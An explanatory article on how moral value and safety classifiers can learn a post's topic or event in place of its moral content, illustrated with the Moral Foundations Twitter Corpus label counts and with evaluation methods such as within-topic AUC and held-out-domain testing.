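# Topic and event confounding in classifiers that detect moral or harmful content

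## What does it mean for a classifier to learn the topic instead of the moral content?

A text classifier assigns a label, such as "hateful", "unsafe" or "appeals to fairness", to a piece of writing. Developers train it on examples that people have already labelled, often gathered in batches such as tweets about one hurricane or comments from one forum. Topic confounding occurs when these batches differ both in subject and in how often each label appears. The classifier can then score well by detecting which event a post is about, even if it hardly responds to the moral judgement or harm that the label stands for.

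"Topic" here means what a text is about, and an event is a topic tied to a time and place. A domain is a set of texts that share a topic, source or collection method. Researchers treat each domain as one unit when they split data for testing.

### How a classifier comes by its rules

The simplest kind of classifier assigns a numerical weight to each word in a list. To judge a post, it adds up the weights of the post's words and converts the sum into a probability that the label applies. During training, the program compares its probability for each labelled post with the label a person gave, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Current classifiers replace the word list with a neural network that reads words in context and has hundreds of millions of weights or more, but they are also trained to reproduce the labels. In both cases, training reinforces whatever helps to reproduce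 the labels, and does not distinguish a word that expresses a moral judgement from one that merely appears in the same batch of posts.

Moral value classifiers label which moral values a text expresses. Social scientists want them because their questions involve millions of posts, which are slow to label by hand. *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) cites studies that used labelled tweets from the Baltimore protests to predict violent protest, and tweets about Hurricane Sandy to study how moral framing relates to charitable donation. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists content moderation and the analysis of political campaigns as other uses.

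Safety classifiers label prompts, responses or actions as safe or harmful. Hate speech detectors do a closely related job on social platforms, and newer guard models screen a language model's inputs and outputs. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser et al., 2026) describes a typical guard model. It labels a user's prompt or a model's response as safe or unsafe and identifies which of 14 categories of harm apply. For prompts, it also identifies any of 11 strategies for bypassing a model's safeguards.

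### The five moral foundations

Most moral value classifiers take their labels from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. According to the theory, people everywhere share a few innate moral sensitivities, each culture builds its own virtues on them, and moral judgement is mostly quick and intuitive. The standard version has five foundations, each with a virtue and a vice. The example words below come from the guide that Hoover and colleagues gave their annotators.

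| Foundation | Concern | Words for the virtue | Words for the vice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care/harm | Kindness, and dislike of others' pain | save, defend, protect, compassion | harm, war, kill, suffer |
| Fairness/cheating | Justice, rights, give and take | fair, equal, justice, honesty | unfair, unequal, unjust, dishonest |
| Loyalty/betrayal | Standing by one's group | solidarity, nation, family, support | betray, abandon, rebel |
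| Authority/subversion | Legitimate rank, law and tradition | duty, law, obligation, order | rebel, chaos, disorder |
| Purity/degradation | Keeping the body and sacred things from contamination | sacred, preserve, pure, serenity | dirty, repulsive, disgusting, revolting |

Some authors call purity "sanctity", and later versions of the theory add a sixth foundation, liberty/oppression. Hoover and colleagues label virtue and vice separately because a post that condemns harm need not express care. Their corpus, the MFTC, contains 35,108 tweets from seven domains, most of them chosen by hashtag or event. Each tweet has either one or more of the ten moral labels or the label "nonmoral".

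Some entries in the word lists, such as "war", "kill", "law", "order" and "family", express moral content in some sentences and plain reporting in others. A news report may mention an evacuation order or list the dead without judging anyone. The annotators' guide gives the example of a tweet threatening to murder a dog because it is too cute, which uses violent words affectionately. A person recognises this at once, but a classifier learns to do so only if the labelled examples happen to penalise taking such words literally.

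### A protest and a storm

Suppose a researcher collects 500 posts about a protest and 500 about a storm. Annotators label 60% of the protest posts "fairness" but only 10% of the storm posts, a difference in label frequency called label shift. The word "march" appears in half of the protest posts and 2% of the storm posts, but within each event it is equally common in posts with and without the fairness label.

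| Posts | Number | Labelled fairness | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest, with "march" | 250 | 150 | 60% |
| Protest, without | 250 | 150 | 60% |
| Storm, with "march" | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Storm, without | 490 | 49 | 10% |
| Both events, with "march" | 260 | 151 | 58% |
| Both events, without | 740 | 199 | 27% |

Within each event, the word "march" does not help predict the fairness label. In the pooled data, posts with "march" are more than twice as likely to carry the label as posts without it, because they come mostly from the protest, where the label is more common. Of the 260 posts with the word, 250 (96%) come from the protest, so their fairness rate is 0.96 × 60% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 58%. Of the 740 posts without it, only 250 (34%) come from the protest, so their rate is 0.34 × 60% + 0.66 × 10% ≈ 27%.

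The event is a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate without either causing the other. A protest leads people to write "march" and to talk about fairness. For a classifier trained on the pooled posts, "march" is then a potential shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but is not what the label should measure.

In the example, "march" multiplies the odds of a fairness label by about 3.8 (151 to 109 with the word, against 199 to 541 without). *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) cites a link of similar size in real data. In MNLI, a widely used collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" multiplies the odds that annotators marked the pair as contradictory by 2.86. Ravuru and Srivastava also warn that a correlation in the data does not show that a trained model uses it. When they edited suspicious patterns out of the text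 to see whether predictions changed, most of the patterns mattered to at least one of their two models, but one with an odds ratio of 10 did not pass this test for either model.

### Why a good score can hide it

Researchers usually test a classifier in-domain, on new examples from the same domains as the training data. They shuffle the 1,000 posts, train on some and test on the rest. The test posts then have the same mixture of protest and storm as the training posts, so any rule that exploits the mixture keeps working.

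Take the crudest such rule: label every protest post "fairness" and no storm post. It gets 300 protest posts and 450 storm posts right, an accuracy of 75%, without looking at a word beyond what gives away the event. The measures most papers report are not much harder on it:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged posts that deserve the label, here 300 of 500, or 60%. **Recall** is the share of deserving posts that the rule flags, here 300 of 350, or 86%. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.60 × 0.86 / (0.60 + 0.86) ≈ 0.71. With several labels, macro F1 counts each label equally and micro F1 gives frequent labels more weight.
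- **AUC** is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so chance is 0.5. A random fairness post comes from the protest and a random other post from the storm about 59% of the time. Another 36% of pairs come from the same event and tie. The AUC is therefore 0.59 + 0.18 ≈ 0.77.

Within the protest alone, or the storm alone, the same rule has an AUC of exactly 0.5.

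A held-out-domain test removes the advantage of recognizing the topic by testing the classifier on a domain absent from its training data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing does this for each dataset in turn. Learning to distinguish posts about a protest from posts about a storm doesn't help a classifier with posts about a third event, unless that event resembles one of the first two.

A lower score on the third event does not prove that the classifier relied on a shortcut. The new event may have a different label rate, its annotators may have followed different rules, or people may express fairness in words that were not in the training data. Hoover and colleagues caution that moral expressions are often specific to a domain. Their example is Freddie Gray, the Black man whose death in police custody set off the Baltimore protests. His name probably carries a different moral meaning among supporters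 of Black Lives Matter than in tweets tagged All Lives Matter. A classifier could have learned the first usage and still misclassify the second.

This pattern is known in machine learning as shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used the term to connect a range of failures that had seemed unrelated. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Image classifiers, for example, recognised cows on grass but missed cows on beaches. In a medical example closer to the protest and the storm, a network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays did well at the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and each hospital had its own rate of pneumonia.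 A moral classifier can likewise learn to recognise the event and rely on that event's fairness rate. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets rarely remove opportunities for shortcuts. Text can also reveal which dataset it came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a simple classifier reading a language model's internal activations identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy.

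### False alarms and misses

Suppose a classifier labels a post as an appeal to fairness whenever it contains the word "march", and that the word is unrelated to the correct label in two new events. The first event is a charity walk, where half of the 500 posts contain "march" and 10% appeal to fairness. The classifier flags 250 posts and is wrong about 225 of them. The second is a pay strike, where 300 of 500 posts appeal to fairness but only 10 contain "march". The classifier finds 6 of the 300. Serious classifiers are less crude than this, but they make similar errors of both kinds.

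A classifier that learns the topic can wrongly flag people who discuss a sensitive subject harmlessly. The Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions at Meta, took up three posts about abortion that Meta's hostile speech classifier had flagged as potentially harmful. Two of them mocked South Carolina lawmakers as willing to kill people in the name of protecting life. Meta removed all three as death threats, then later admitted the error and restored them. The topic may not explain these mistakes, though, because the captions on those two posts used the word "kill", and six of the seven human reviewers who looked at the three posts made the same mistake as the classifier.

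Guard models face a small-scale version of this problem with single words. XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, contains the question "How can I not bomb the test at school?", which comes from a student worried about an exam. The guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flags only 4% of such prompts, so the problem is tractable, at least for trigger words on a public benchmark. But Zaratiana and colleagues list sensitivity to benign trigger words as a remaining problem for GLiGuard. They report that it has an F1 of 74 when judging model responses on XSTest, while the best guard in their comparison reaches 95.

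Averages make such errors easy to overlook. Ravuru and Srivastava trained a standard toxicity classifier on online comments and measured an average accuracy of about 93%. They split the comments into sixteen groups, by whether a comment was toxic and which of eight identities it mentioned. Accuracy in the worst group was 59%.

Classifiers miss harmful posts about new events partly because events change the language. *Hatevolution* (2025) gives the examples of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult in Britain, and a set of terms for Asian communities that grew more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic. *HALTT* (2026) reports that studies consistently find hate speech classifiers perform much worse on text written long before or after their training data. Collecting and hand-labelling a new dataset typically takes months, as *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought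 Reasoning* (2023) points out, and by then the wave of abuse may have passed.

*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested existing detectors on six topics that became prominent after the older datasets were complete. Most commercial tools performed far better on anti-Asian hate and abuse over the war in Ukraine than on abuse about masks, vaccines or the Capitol riot. Further training on just 540 synthetic examples about the new topics raised the F1 of one open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 61 to 77. Some of the weakness on new topics surely comes from gaps in topical coverage. But the usual definition of hate speech, which *PersonaHate* adopts, concerns attacks on people for inherent characteristics such as race or religion, and wearing a mask is not one. A detector that doesn't flag insults to mask-wearers may therefore be correct under that definition.

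## How does collecting posts by hashtag or event tie topic to label?

Few tweets make moral judgements, so researchers who labelled a random sample would have to pay trained annotators to read thousands of posts to find a handful of examples of each value. Hoover and colleagues report that, in their experience, every category of moral sentiment is rare, and they designed the MFTC around that problem. They looked for subjects that they already knew to be morally charged and that enough people tweeted about. For variety, they included one movement associated with the political left (Black Lives Matter), one associated with the right (All Lives Matter), an election that involved both sides and a hurricane associated with neither.

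Hoover and colleagues chose the parts of the corpus because they differed in moral content. This is a sensible way to get varied examples on a limited budget, but it also builds label shift into the corpus.

### Seven parts and their filters

The parts differ in source as well as subject. Hoover and colleagues bought most of the tweets from two data resellers, Spinn3r and Gnip, scraped the election tweets themselves, and took one part from a collection that Davidson and colleagues built in 2017 for hate speech research.

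| Part | Which tweets | Supplier | Tweets | Usual number of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | #AllLivesMatter, #BlueLivesMatter | Spinn3r | 4,424 | 3 |
| Black Lives Matter | #BLM, #BlackLivesMatter | Spinn3r | 5,257 | 5 |
| Baltimore protests | All tweets from cities with protests over Freddie Gray's death | Gnip | 5,593 | 3 |
| 2016 US election | Followers of Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and three newspapers | Twitter's own interface | 5,358 | 4 |
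| Hurricane Sandy | #HurricaneSandy, #Sandy | Gnip | 4,591 | 3 |
| #MeToo | Mentions of accounts linked to high-profile allegations of sexual misconduct | Gnip | 4,891 | 3 or 4 |
| Davidson | Tweets containing words from a hate-speech lexicon | Davidson and colleagues | 4,873 | 3 |

Every tweet collected by hashtag contains that hashtag, so one word is enough to identify a tweet as coming from the hurricane part. Cleaning the text does not necessarily remove such clues. In *Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction*, Lin, Hoover and colleagues (2017) stripped user names, links and punctuation from an earlier set of hurricane tweets, but their printed examples still contain "Sandy", "newjersey" and "govchristie" (the state's governor at the time). The Baltimore tweets were selected by place and the election tweets by whom people follow, so a tweet can be included without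 mentioning the protests or the election at all. That probably explains some of the 68% of Baltimore tweets labeled "nonmoral".

The parts also come from different years. Sandy struck in 2012 and the Baltimore protests were in 2015. *MOTIV* (2024), a paper on a visual tool for exploring moral framing, dates the Black Lives Matter and All Lives Matter tweets to 2014–2016. A classifier that learns the slang or public figures of a particular year therefore also learns the topic. When performance differs between two parts, the cause could be the subject, the year or the filter, and the comparison alone is not enough to separate them.

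### Selection by moral vocabulary

Even on these subjects, moral tweets were too rare for random sampling, so Hoover and colleagues further filtered the tweets using distributed dictionary representation. This technique represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar contexts. It averages the vectors of a few seed words for a value, averages the vectors of the words in a tweet, and measures how closely the two averages point in the same direction. In each domain, they took the 500 tweets closest to each of the ten virtues and vices, plus 500 whose scores were near zero. That gives 11 × 500 = 5,500 tweets per domain, or fewer after removing duplicates. The Baltimore part has 5,593, so they cannot have followed this procedure exactly in every domain.

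Every domain supplied 500 candidates for "degradation", but the labels were still uneven. Annotators gave that label to only 28 tweets in the Baltimore part and to 941 in the #MeToo part, far more than the 500 picked for it. A tweet's closeness to moral vocabulary is a weak guide to moral judgement, and its reliability evidently depends on the subject.

The selection also makes label rates in the corpus a poor estimate of rates on Twitter. If 19% of the #MeToo tweets in the corpus express degradation, the share among all tweets about the movement is probably much lower, because the sample was chosen mainly for its moral vocabulary.

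### Annotators differ by topic too

Hoover and colleagues gave a tweet a label if at least half of its annotators chose that label. With three annotators this takes two votes, with four it also takes two, and with five it takes three. Suppose that each annotator, independently of the others, has a 20% chance of marking a given value in a given tweet. The number of annotators then changes the label rate even though nothing about the tweets or the people differs:

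| Annotators | Votes needed | Chance that the tweet gets the label | Chance that at least one annotator marks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (as for most Sandy tweets) | 2 | 10% | 49% |
| 4 (as for most election tweets) | 2 | 18% | 59% |
| 5 (as for most Black Lives Matter tweets) | 3 | 6% | 67% |

Real annotators agree more often than independent ones would, which shrinks these gaps, but the effect on the MFTC is still substantial. Election tweets received 2,979 moral labels from an even number of annotators, and 61% of those were ties. A strict majority rule would therefore remove roughly 1,800 of the 3,382 moral labels in the election part, or more than half. It would remove about a third in the #MeToo part and none in the Hurricane Sandy part, where every tweet had exactly three annotators.

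A researcher using the tool in *MOTIV* was puzzled that most of the tweets expressing care came from All Lives Matter, since earlier research associates care with political liberals. The voting threshold could account for some of the difference in care. In the MFTC's label counts, care appears in 10% of All Lives Matter tweets and 6% of Black Lives Matter tweets, matching the table's figures for three and five annotators with identical habits. The match is partly luck because it depends on the assumed 20%, and harm is less common in All Lives Matter tweets (17%) than in Black Lives Matter tweets (20%).

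A looser rule shifts the rates in the opposite direction. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, count a moral foundation as present if at least one annotator marked it. Under that rule, the tweets with five annotators gain labels, as the table's last column shows.

The annotators vary as well. Hoover and colleagues describe 13 undergraduates at one university, ten of them liberal to some degree. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) counted 23 annotators in the data and linked those who had labelled the same tweets. When they dropped links of fewer than 500 shared tweets, the annotators split into separate clusters, and they conclude that some groups never saw a common tweet. Hoover and colleagues had assigned annotators to subsets that each came from a single topic, so the clusters probably follow topics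 at least roughly.

This matters because annotators have marked habits. Ren and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model, to predict each person's individual labels. Its macro F1 rose from 62.6 to 66.8 when they added three adjustable numbers per annotator for each foundation, representing a leaning towards the virtue, the vice or neither. A fuller description of each annotator raised it to 72.8. When they used this last model to predict how all 23 people would label every tweet and averaged the answers, it did substantially worse at matching the majority labels. They attribute the drop to predicting labels for tweets that an annotator had never seen, possibly from a very different domain. A classifier that associates hurricanes with care may therefore have partly learned the habits of the people who labelled the hurricane tweets.

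Agreement between annotators also varies between parts of the corpus. Hoover and colleagues measured it with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For subversion, kappa was 0.53 in the Black Lives Matter tweets and 0.05 in the Baltimore tweets, although the label is about equally common in both. A classifier can therefore learn little that is reliable about subversion from the Baltimore tweets, but it can still recognise their topic just as easily.

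### The label counts

*Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values* (Liscio, Dondera and colleagues, 2022) lists how many tweets in each part carry each label. A tweet with several labels counts toward each of them.

| Label | All Lives Matter | Baltimore | Black Lives Matter | Davidson | Election | #MeToo | Sandy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 456 | 171 | 321 | 9 | 398 | 206 | 992 | 2,553 |
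| Harm | 735 | 244 | 1,037 | 138 | 588 | 433 | 793 | 3,968 |
| Fairness | 515 | 133 | 522 | 4 | 560 | 391 | 179 | 2,304 |
| Cheating | 505 | 519 | 876 | 62 | 620 | 685 | 459 | 3,726 |
| Loyalty | 244 | 373 | 523 | 41 | 207 | 322 | 415 | 2,125 |
| Betrayal | 40 | 621 | 169 | 41 | 128 | 366 | 146 | 1,511 |
| Authority | 244 | 17 | 276 | 20 | 169 | 415 | 443 | 1,584 |
| Subversion | 91 | 257 | 303 | 7 | 165 | 874 | 451 | 2,148 |
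| Purity | 81 | 40 | 108 | 5 | 409 | 173 | 56 | 872 |
| Degradation | 122 | 28 | 186 | 67 | 138 | 941 | 91 | 1,573 |
| Nonmoral | 1,744 | 3,826 | 1,583 | 4,509 | 2,501 | 1,565 | 1,313 | 17,041 |
| Tweets in part | 4,424 | 5,593 | 5,257 | 4,873 | 5,358 | 4,891 | 4,591 | 34,987 |

The bottom row comes from Hoover and colleagues' description of how they gathered each part, because Liscio and colleagues print the totals for the last four parts in the wrong columns. The error is clearest in the Davidson column, where they print the election's total of 5,358 tweets, but the labels add up to only 4,903 even though every tweet has at least one. They also swap the totals for #MeToo and Sandy. *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (Liscio, Araque and colleagues, 2023) reprints the same misplaced totals. The corrected totals add up to 34,987, the number of tweets that Nguyen and colleagues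 found in the released corpus, slightly below the 35,108 that Hoover and colleagues announced.

Hoover and colleagues' label table has a different fault. Its Sandy column lists no subversion, 971 cases of betrayal and 636 of degradation. Most of the column matches the counts above if one shifts it by a row, so it looks like a typesetting error. The earlier hurricane set supports this reading, because Lin and colleagues counted 574 of its 4,191 tweets for loyalty and betrayal together and 159 for purity and degradation together, close to the 561 and 147 in the table above. The error also appears in the text of the article, where Hoover and colleagues illustrate the variation between domains by saying that about 14% of the Sandy tweets express degradation. The correct figure is about 2%, but their general point still holds because degradation reaches 19% in the #MeToo part.

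The nonmoral label varies most, from 29% of the hurricane tweets to 93% of the Davidson tweets. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, a 2026 study that still uses the MFTC, describes the Davidson part as a hard test case because it is vulgar and contains a lot of African American English. A classifier trained on the whole corpus could learn to treat slurs, swearing or features of that dialect as signs that a tweet is nonmoral.

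### What the topic alone can predict

These counts are enough to build a topic-only baseline, a predictor that knows which part a tweet comes from and nothing else about it. Take the rule that every #MeToo tweet expresses degradation. It flags 4,891 tweets and is right about 941 of them, a precision of 19%. The corpus has 1,573 degradation tweets in all, so recall is 60%. The F1 score is 2 × 941 / (4,891 + 1,573) ≈ 0.29. Labelling every tweet in the corpus "degradation" would score 0.09. The same calculation works for other labels concentrated in one part:

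| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if every tweet gets the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #MeToo means degradation | 19% | 60% | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Sandy means care | 22% | 39% | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| #MeToo means subversion | 18% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Baltimore means betrayal | 11% | 41% | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| The election means purity | 8% | 47% | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The source of the counts makes little difference to the main example. With Hoover and colleagues' faulty Sandy column, the degradation rule would still score 0.27 and the betrayal rule 0.16.

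An F1 of 0.29 is low, but rare moral labels are hard for any classifier to predict. Hoover and colleagues' best classifier, a neural network, reached 0.41 across the whole corpus on purity and degradation merged into one label. The baseline looks better on other measures. Its AUC is 0.79 when it scores each tweet by the degradation rate of its part of the corpus. Predicting the nonmoral label for every tweet in Baltimore and Davidson, and for no others, is right 69% of the time, against 51% for always giving the more common answer.

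These numbers measure only what a classifier could gain from recognising which part a tweet comes from. They probably understate how much it could gain from topic, because each part covers many smaller subjects. Within #MeToo, for example, rates of degradation may well differ from one accused person to another, and a classifier could also use whom a tweet mentions to predict its label.

### Reddit comments and news sentences

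Two other large collections use the same theory but sample differently. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) takes comments from 12 subreddits, which are user-run forums on particular subjects, and groups them into US politics, French politics and everyday life. It splits fairness into equality and proportionality (the idea that rewards should match merit) and adds a label for moral judgements that fit no foundation. The paper reports 16,123 comments, but the released version of the corpus has 17,886.

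Sampling by forum avoids hashtags but reproduces much of the MFTC's structure. The French comments date from the first half of 2017 and had to mention a presidential candidate by name, while the others date from January 2020 to January 2021. Half of the comments in each group scored in the top 5% for closeness to moral seed words. Five annotators did most of the labelling, which limits variation between annotators, but about half of the political comments had four annotators and most of the everyday ones had three.

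The labels still vary by forum. Care appears in 31% of comments from r/relationship_advice and 1.5% of those from r/nostalgia. Labelling every comment from r/relationship_advice, r/AmItheAsshole (where people ask whether they behaved badly) and r/confession as care gives a precision of 26%, a recall of 51% and an F1 of 0.34, compared with an F1 of 0.20 for labelling everything care. Subreddits also have their own norms and regular members, so comparing forums doesn't separate the effect of subject from that of community.

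The news collection comes from work by Hopp and colleagues in 2021 on the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list of about 3,200 words weighted by their association with each foundation. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the collection contains 1,010 articles, mostly about politics, from GDELT, a large database of news coverage. Each annotator received an article and a single foundation, and highlighted every passage that expressed that foundation. Nguyen and colleagues then split the articles into about 34,000 sentences and counted a sentence as positive if any part of it was highlighted.

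These sentences were not selected by hashtag or forum, and the foundations are unusually evenly represented, with four of the five each appearing in 24–25% of sentences. This may be partly because the design told annotators what to look for. Topic enters through the article. Sentences from one article share names, places and a subject, and often an annotator. If researchers split the data at random by sentence, neighbouring sentences end up in both the training and the test set, and a classifier can score higher by recognising the story.

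Pooling collections also links source to label. In the data that Nguyen and colleagues combined, loyalty appears in 31% of tweets, 24% of news sentences and 11% of Reddit comments. A model trained on the mixture can improve its predictions of loyalty somewhat just by distinguishing tweets from Reddit comments.

### Corpora from 2025 and 2026

Several recent projects keep or inherit the older pattern. The corpus in *That is Unacceptable* (2025) consists of 2,094 comments about one subject, "canceling", the public withdrawal of support from someone over their conduct. Its 57 annotators include students, activists and researchers, a far more varied group than the MFTC's. With only one subject, the corpus has no confounding between broad topics, but it also has no second topic on which to test a classifier. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual benchmark on moral values and hate speech, used two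 Brazilian annotators for its Portuguese part, so its annotators vary with language. The translation study mentioned above converts the MFTC and the Reddit corpus into Polish, which changes the words but preserves the link between each source and its labels.

Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) weaken the link between topic and label through the way they sample German texts for *The Moralization Corpus*. They study moralisation, the use of moral values to back a demand. Using a dictionary of about 3,000 words that can signal morality, they retrieved passages containing at least one of these words, in equal measure from seven genres, including parliamentary debates, court reports, letters to the editor and Wikipedia discussions. Annotators then separated moralising passages from those that used the same vocabulary neutrally, and the neutral passages stayed in the corpus as negative examples.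 For example, one passage attacks a mayor for keeping silent about child poverty, while another reports that researchers collected data on it. A classifier that only recognises the subject gets one of the two wrong, because their labels differ.

Most of the 11,503 passages are neutral, which gives a classifier many examples from which to learn that a moral word alone does not make a passage moralising. But a classifier can still use genre to guess the type of value. Fairness makes up 16% of the values that annotators found in the whole corpus but 28% of those in Wikipedia discussions, because editors there argue about rules and equal treatment. The share of moralising passages also rises from 18% in the training data to 45% in the test data, mainly because Becker and colleagues rechecked the neutral passages only in the test set.

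## How can one test whether a classifier relies on topic?

Tests for topic reliance can use the labels alone, a classifier's existing scores, a new split of the data, or edited texts. Those later in this list take more work and generally support stronger conclusions.

### What the topic alone predicts

The baselines in the previous section, such as an F1 of 0.29 for calling every #MeToo tweet "degradation", treated the known divisions of a corpus as topics. Many corpora have no such divisions. In *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023) used clustering software to find the topics instead. They classified 42,000 German paragraphs from the European Parliament, half originally written in German and half translated from Spanish. The translations mention Spanish places more often, so a classifier could succeed by using place names instead of features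 of translated language.

Borah and colleagues assign each topic the class that most of its paragraphs belong to, then count how many paragraphs this rule gets right. With two equally large topics, one three-quarters original and the other three-quarters translated, the rule is right 75% of the time. On the real data, with 207 topics, it was right 62% of the time. They propose using this figure, which they call the "topic floor", instead of 50% as the score a classifier has to beat.

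Chance inflates the floor, because even random labels leave most topics with a slight majority of one class. With 207 equally large topics of about 200 paragraphs each, random labels would give a floor of roughly 53%, and smaller topics would push it higher. Choosing each topic's class on one half of the data and measuring the rule's accuracy on the other half avoids this inflation.

A high floor shows that a classifier could use topic as a shortcut, but not that it does. Borah and colleagues found that BERT could learn to predict which of the 207 topics a paragraph belonged to with 57% accuracy, so a classifier can pick up this information. They also warn that some of the discovered topics may reflect genuine signs of translation. The best classifiers for detecting translation exceed 90% accuracy, so these topics cannot explain the whole score, but the floor does not show how much they contributed.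 A floor close to chance is evidence only against reliance on topics as broad as the ones the software found.

### Scores inside each topic

The next test needs a classifier's scores and the topic of each text. In the example of the protest and the storm, a model that gives every post its event's fairness rate, 0.6 or 0.1, ranks posts exactly as the crude event rule did. Its AUC is therefore the same, about 0.77 overall and 0.5 inside each event, where every pair is a tie. Counting the pairs shows where the pooled figure comes from:

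| Fairness post from | Other post from | Pairs | Ranked correctly (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | Storm | 300 × 450 = 135,000 | 135,000 |
| Protest | Protest | 300 × 200 = 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Storm | Storm | 50 × 450 = 22,500 | 11,250 |
| Storm | Protest | 50 × 200 = 10,000 | 0 |
| All | All | 227,500 | 176,250 |

The pooled AUC is 176,250 / 227,500 ≈ 0.775.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, give the general formula. For topics *a* and *b*,

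AUC = Σₐ Σ_b P(topic *a* | positive) × P(topic *b* | negative) × AUC(*a*, *b*),

where AUC(*a*, *b*) is the chance that a positive example from *a* outscores a negative one from *b*. The within-topic scores are the terms with *a* = *b*, and they often carry little weight. For degradation in the MFTC, only 13% of the pairs behind a pooled AUC come from the same part of the corpus. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, rediscovered the same identity and illustrate it with six examples in two clusters. The pooled AUC is 0.89, although the model does no better than chance in one of the clusters.

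Toxicity researchers already score classifiers this way for identity groups. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) defines a "subgroup AUC", computed only on comments that mention a given identity. An earlier measure, pinned AUC, combined the subgroup's comments with an equally large sample of all comments. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) shows that its value changes with the groups' label rates even when the bias stays the same. To keep differences in label rates between topics from affecting the score, a researcher should therefore compute it on one topic at a time.

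Within-topic scores have the opposite weakness, because they miss errors in ranking posts from different topics. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Its AUC was similar within each race, at 0.74 for Black defendants and 0.70 for white defendants. But it ranked Black defendants who did not reoffend as lower risk than white violent reoffenders only 60% of the time, against 81% with the races reversed. A moral classifier could likewise rank protest posts reasonably well against each other but score them all too high relative to posts on other topics. Detecting this requires comparing posts between topics as well as within them.

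If the pooled score is high but every within-topic score is near 0.5, the classifier has learned little except the topic. A high within-topic score shows that it has learned something more, though this may be a narrower topic, such as which accused person a #MeToo tweet mentions. The test is hard to apply when a topic has few positive examples. The Davidson part of the MFTC has five tweets labelled "purity", and with so few positives a random classifier will often get an AUC anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75.

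### Holding out a domain

Within-topic scores still come from domains that the classifier saw in training, and a held-out-domain test removes that familiarity. Machine-learning researchers study the problem under the name domain generalisation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a standard test bed for it from seven image collections. Their protocol hides each domain in turn, trains on the others and scores the result on the hidden one. For the MFTC it would run as follows:

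1. Set aside one part, for example the hurricane tweets, and remove any copies of them from the other six.
2. Choose the model's settings, such as the learning rate and the number of training steps, from the six remaining parts.
3. Train on those six parts with the chosen settings.
4. Score the model once on the hurricane tweets.
5. Repeat for every part, and report the seven scores as well as their average.

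The choice of what to hold out depends on which shortcut the researcher suspects. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with realistic splits. It separates product reviews by reviewer, online comments by the article they appeared under, tumour images by hospital and satellite images by year.

| Held-out unit | Clues that the split removes | Clues that may remain |
|---|---|---|
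| Topic or event | The event's names, hashtags and label rate | Authors who posted about several events, and related events |
| Author | Personal style and repeated opinions | The topic |
| Period | Later slang, people and events | Topics that run for years |
| Dataset | The collection filter and, usually, the annotators | Posts that two datasets share |

The last row describes the leave-one-dataset-out design that *When Benchmarks Lie* applies to 18 datasets of prompts.

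Test data can leak into training under any of these splits. An activist who tweeted under both #BlackLivesMatter and #MeToo may repeat the same phrases, and a retweet with one altered word is nearly the same example. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that the usual version of a rotated-digit benchmark reuses the same 1,000 handwritten digits, rotated to different angles, in every domain. They regard this as leaking test data, and gave each domain its own digits. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, describe two leaks that Arango and colleagues found in well-known hate speech detectors. One team had computed its text features from the training and test posts together. Another had duplicated examples of the rarer class before splitting the data, so copies of the same post could appear in both sets. Researchers should therefore group posts by author, conversation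 and near-duplicate text before splitting them by domain.

#### Choosing settings without seeing the answer

Step 2 is harder than it looks because researchers normally pick the settings that do best on a validation set resembling the test set, and here no such set exists. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three ways of choosing settings: validating on spare examples from the training domains, holding out each training domain in turn and validating on it, and validating on the test domain itself. They call the last option an "oracle" and do not accept it as a valid benchmark, because it uses the domain that is supposed to be unseen.

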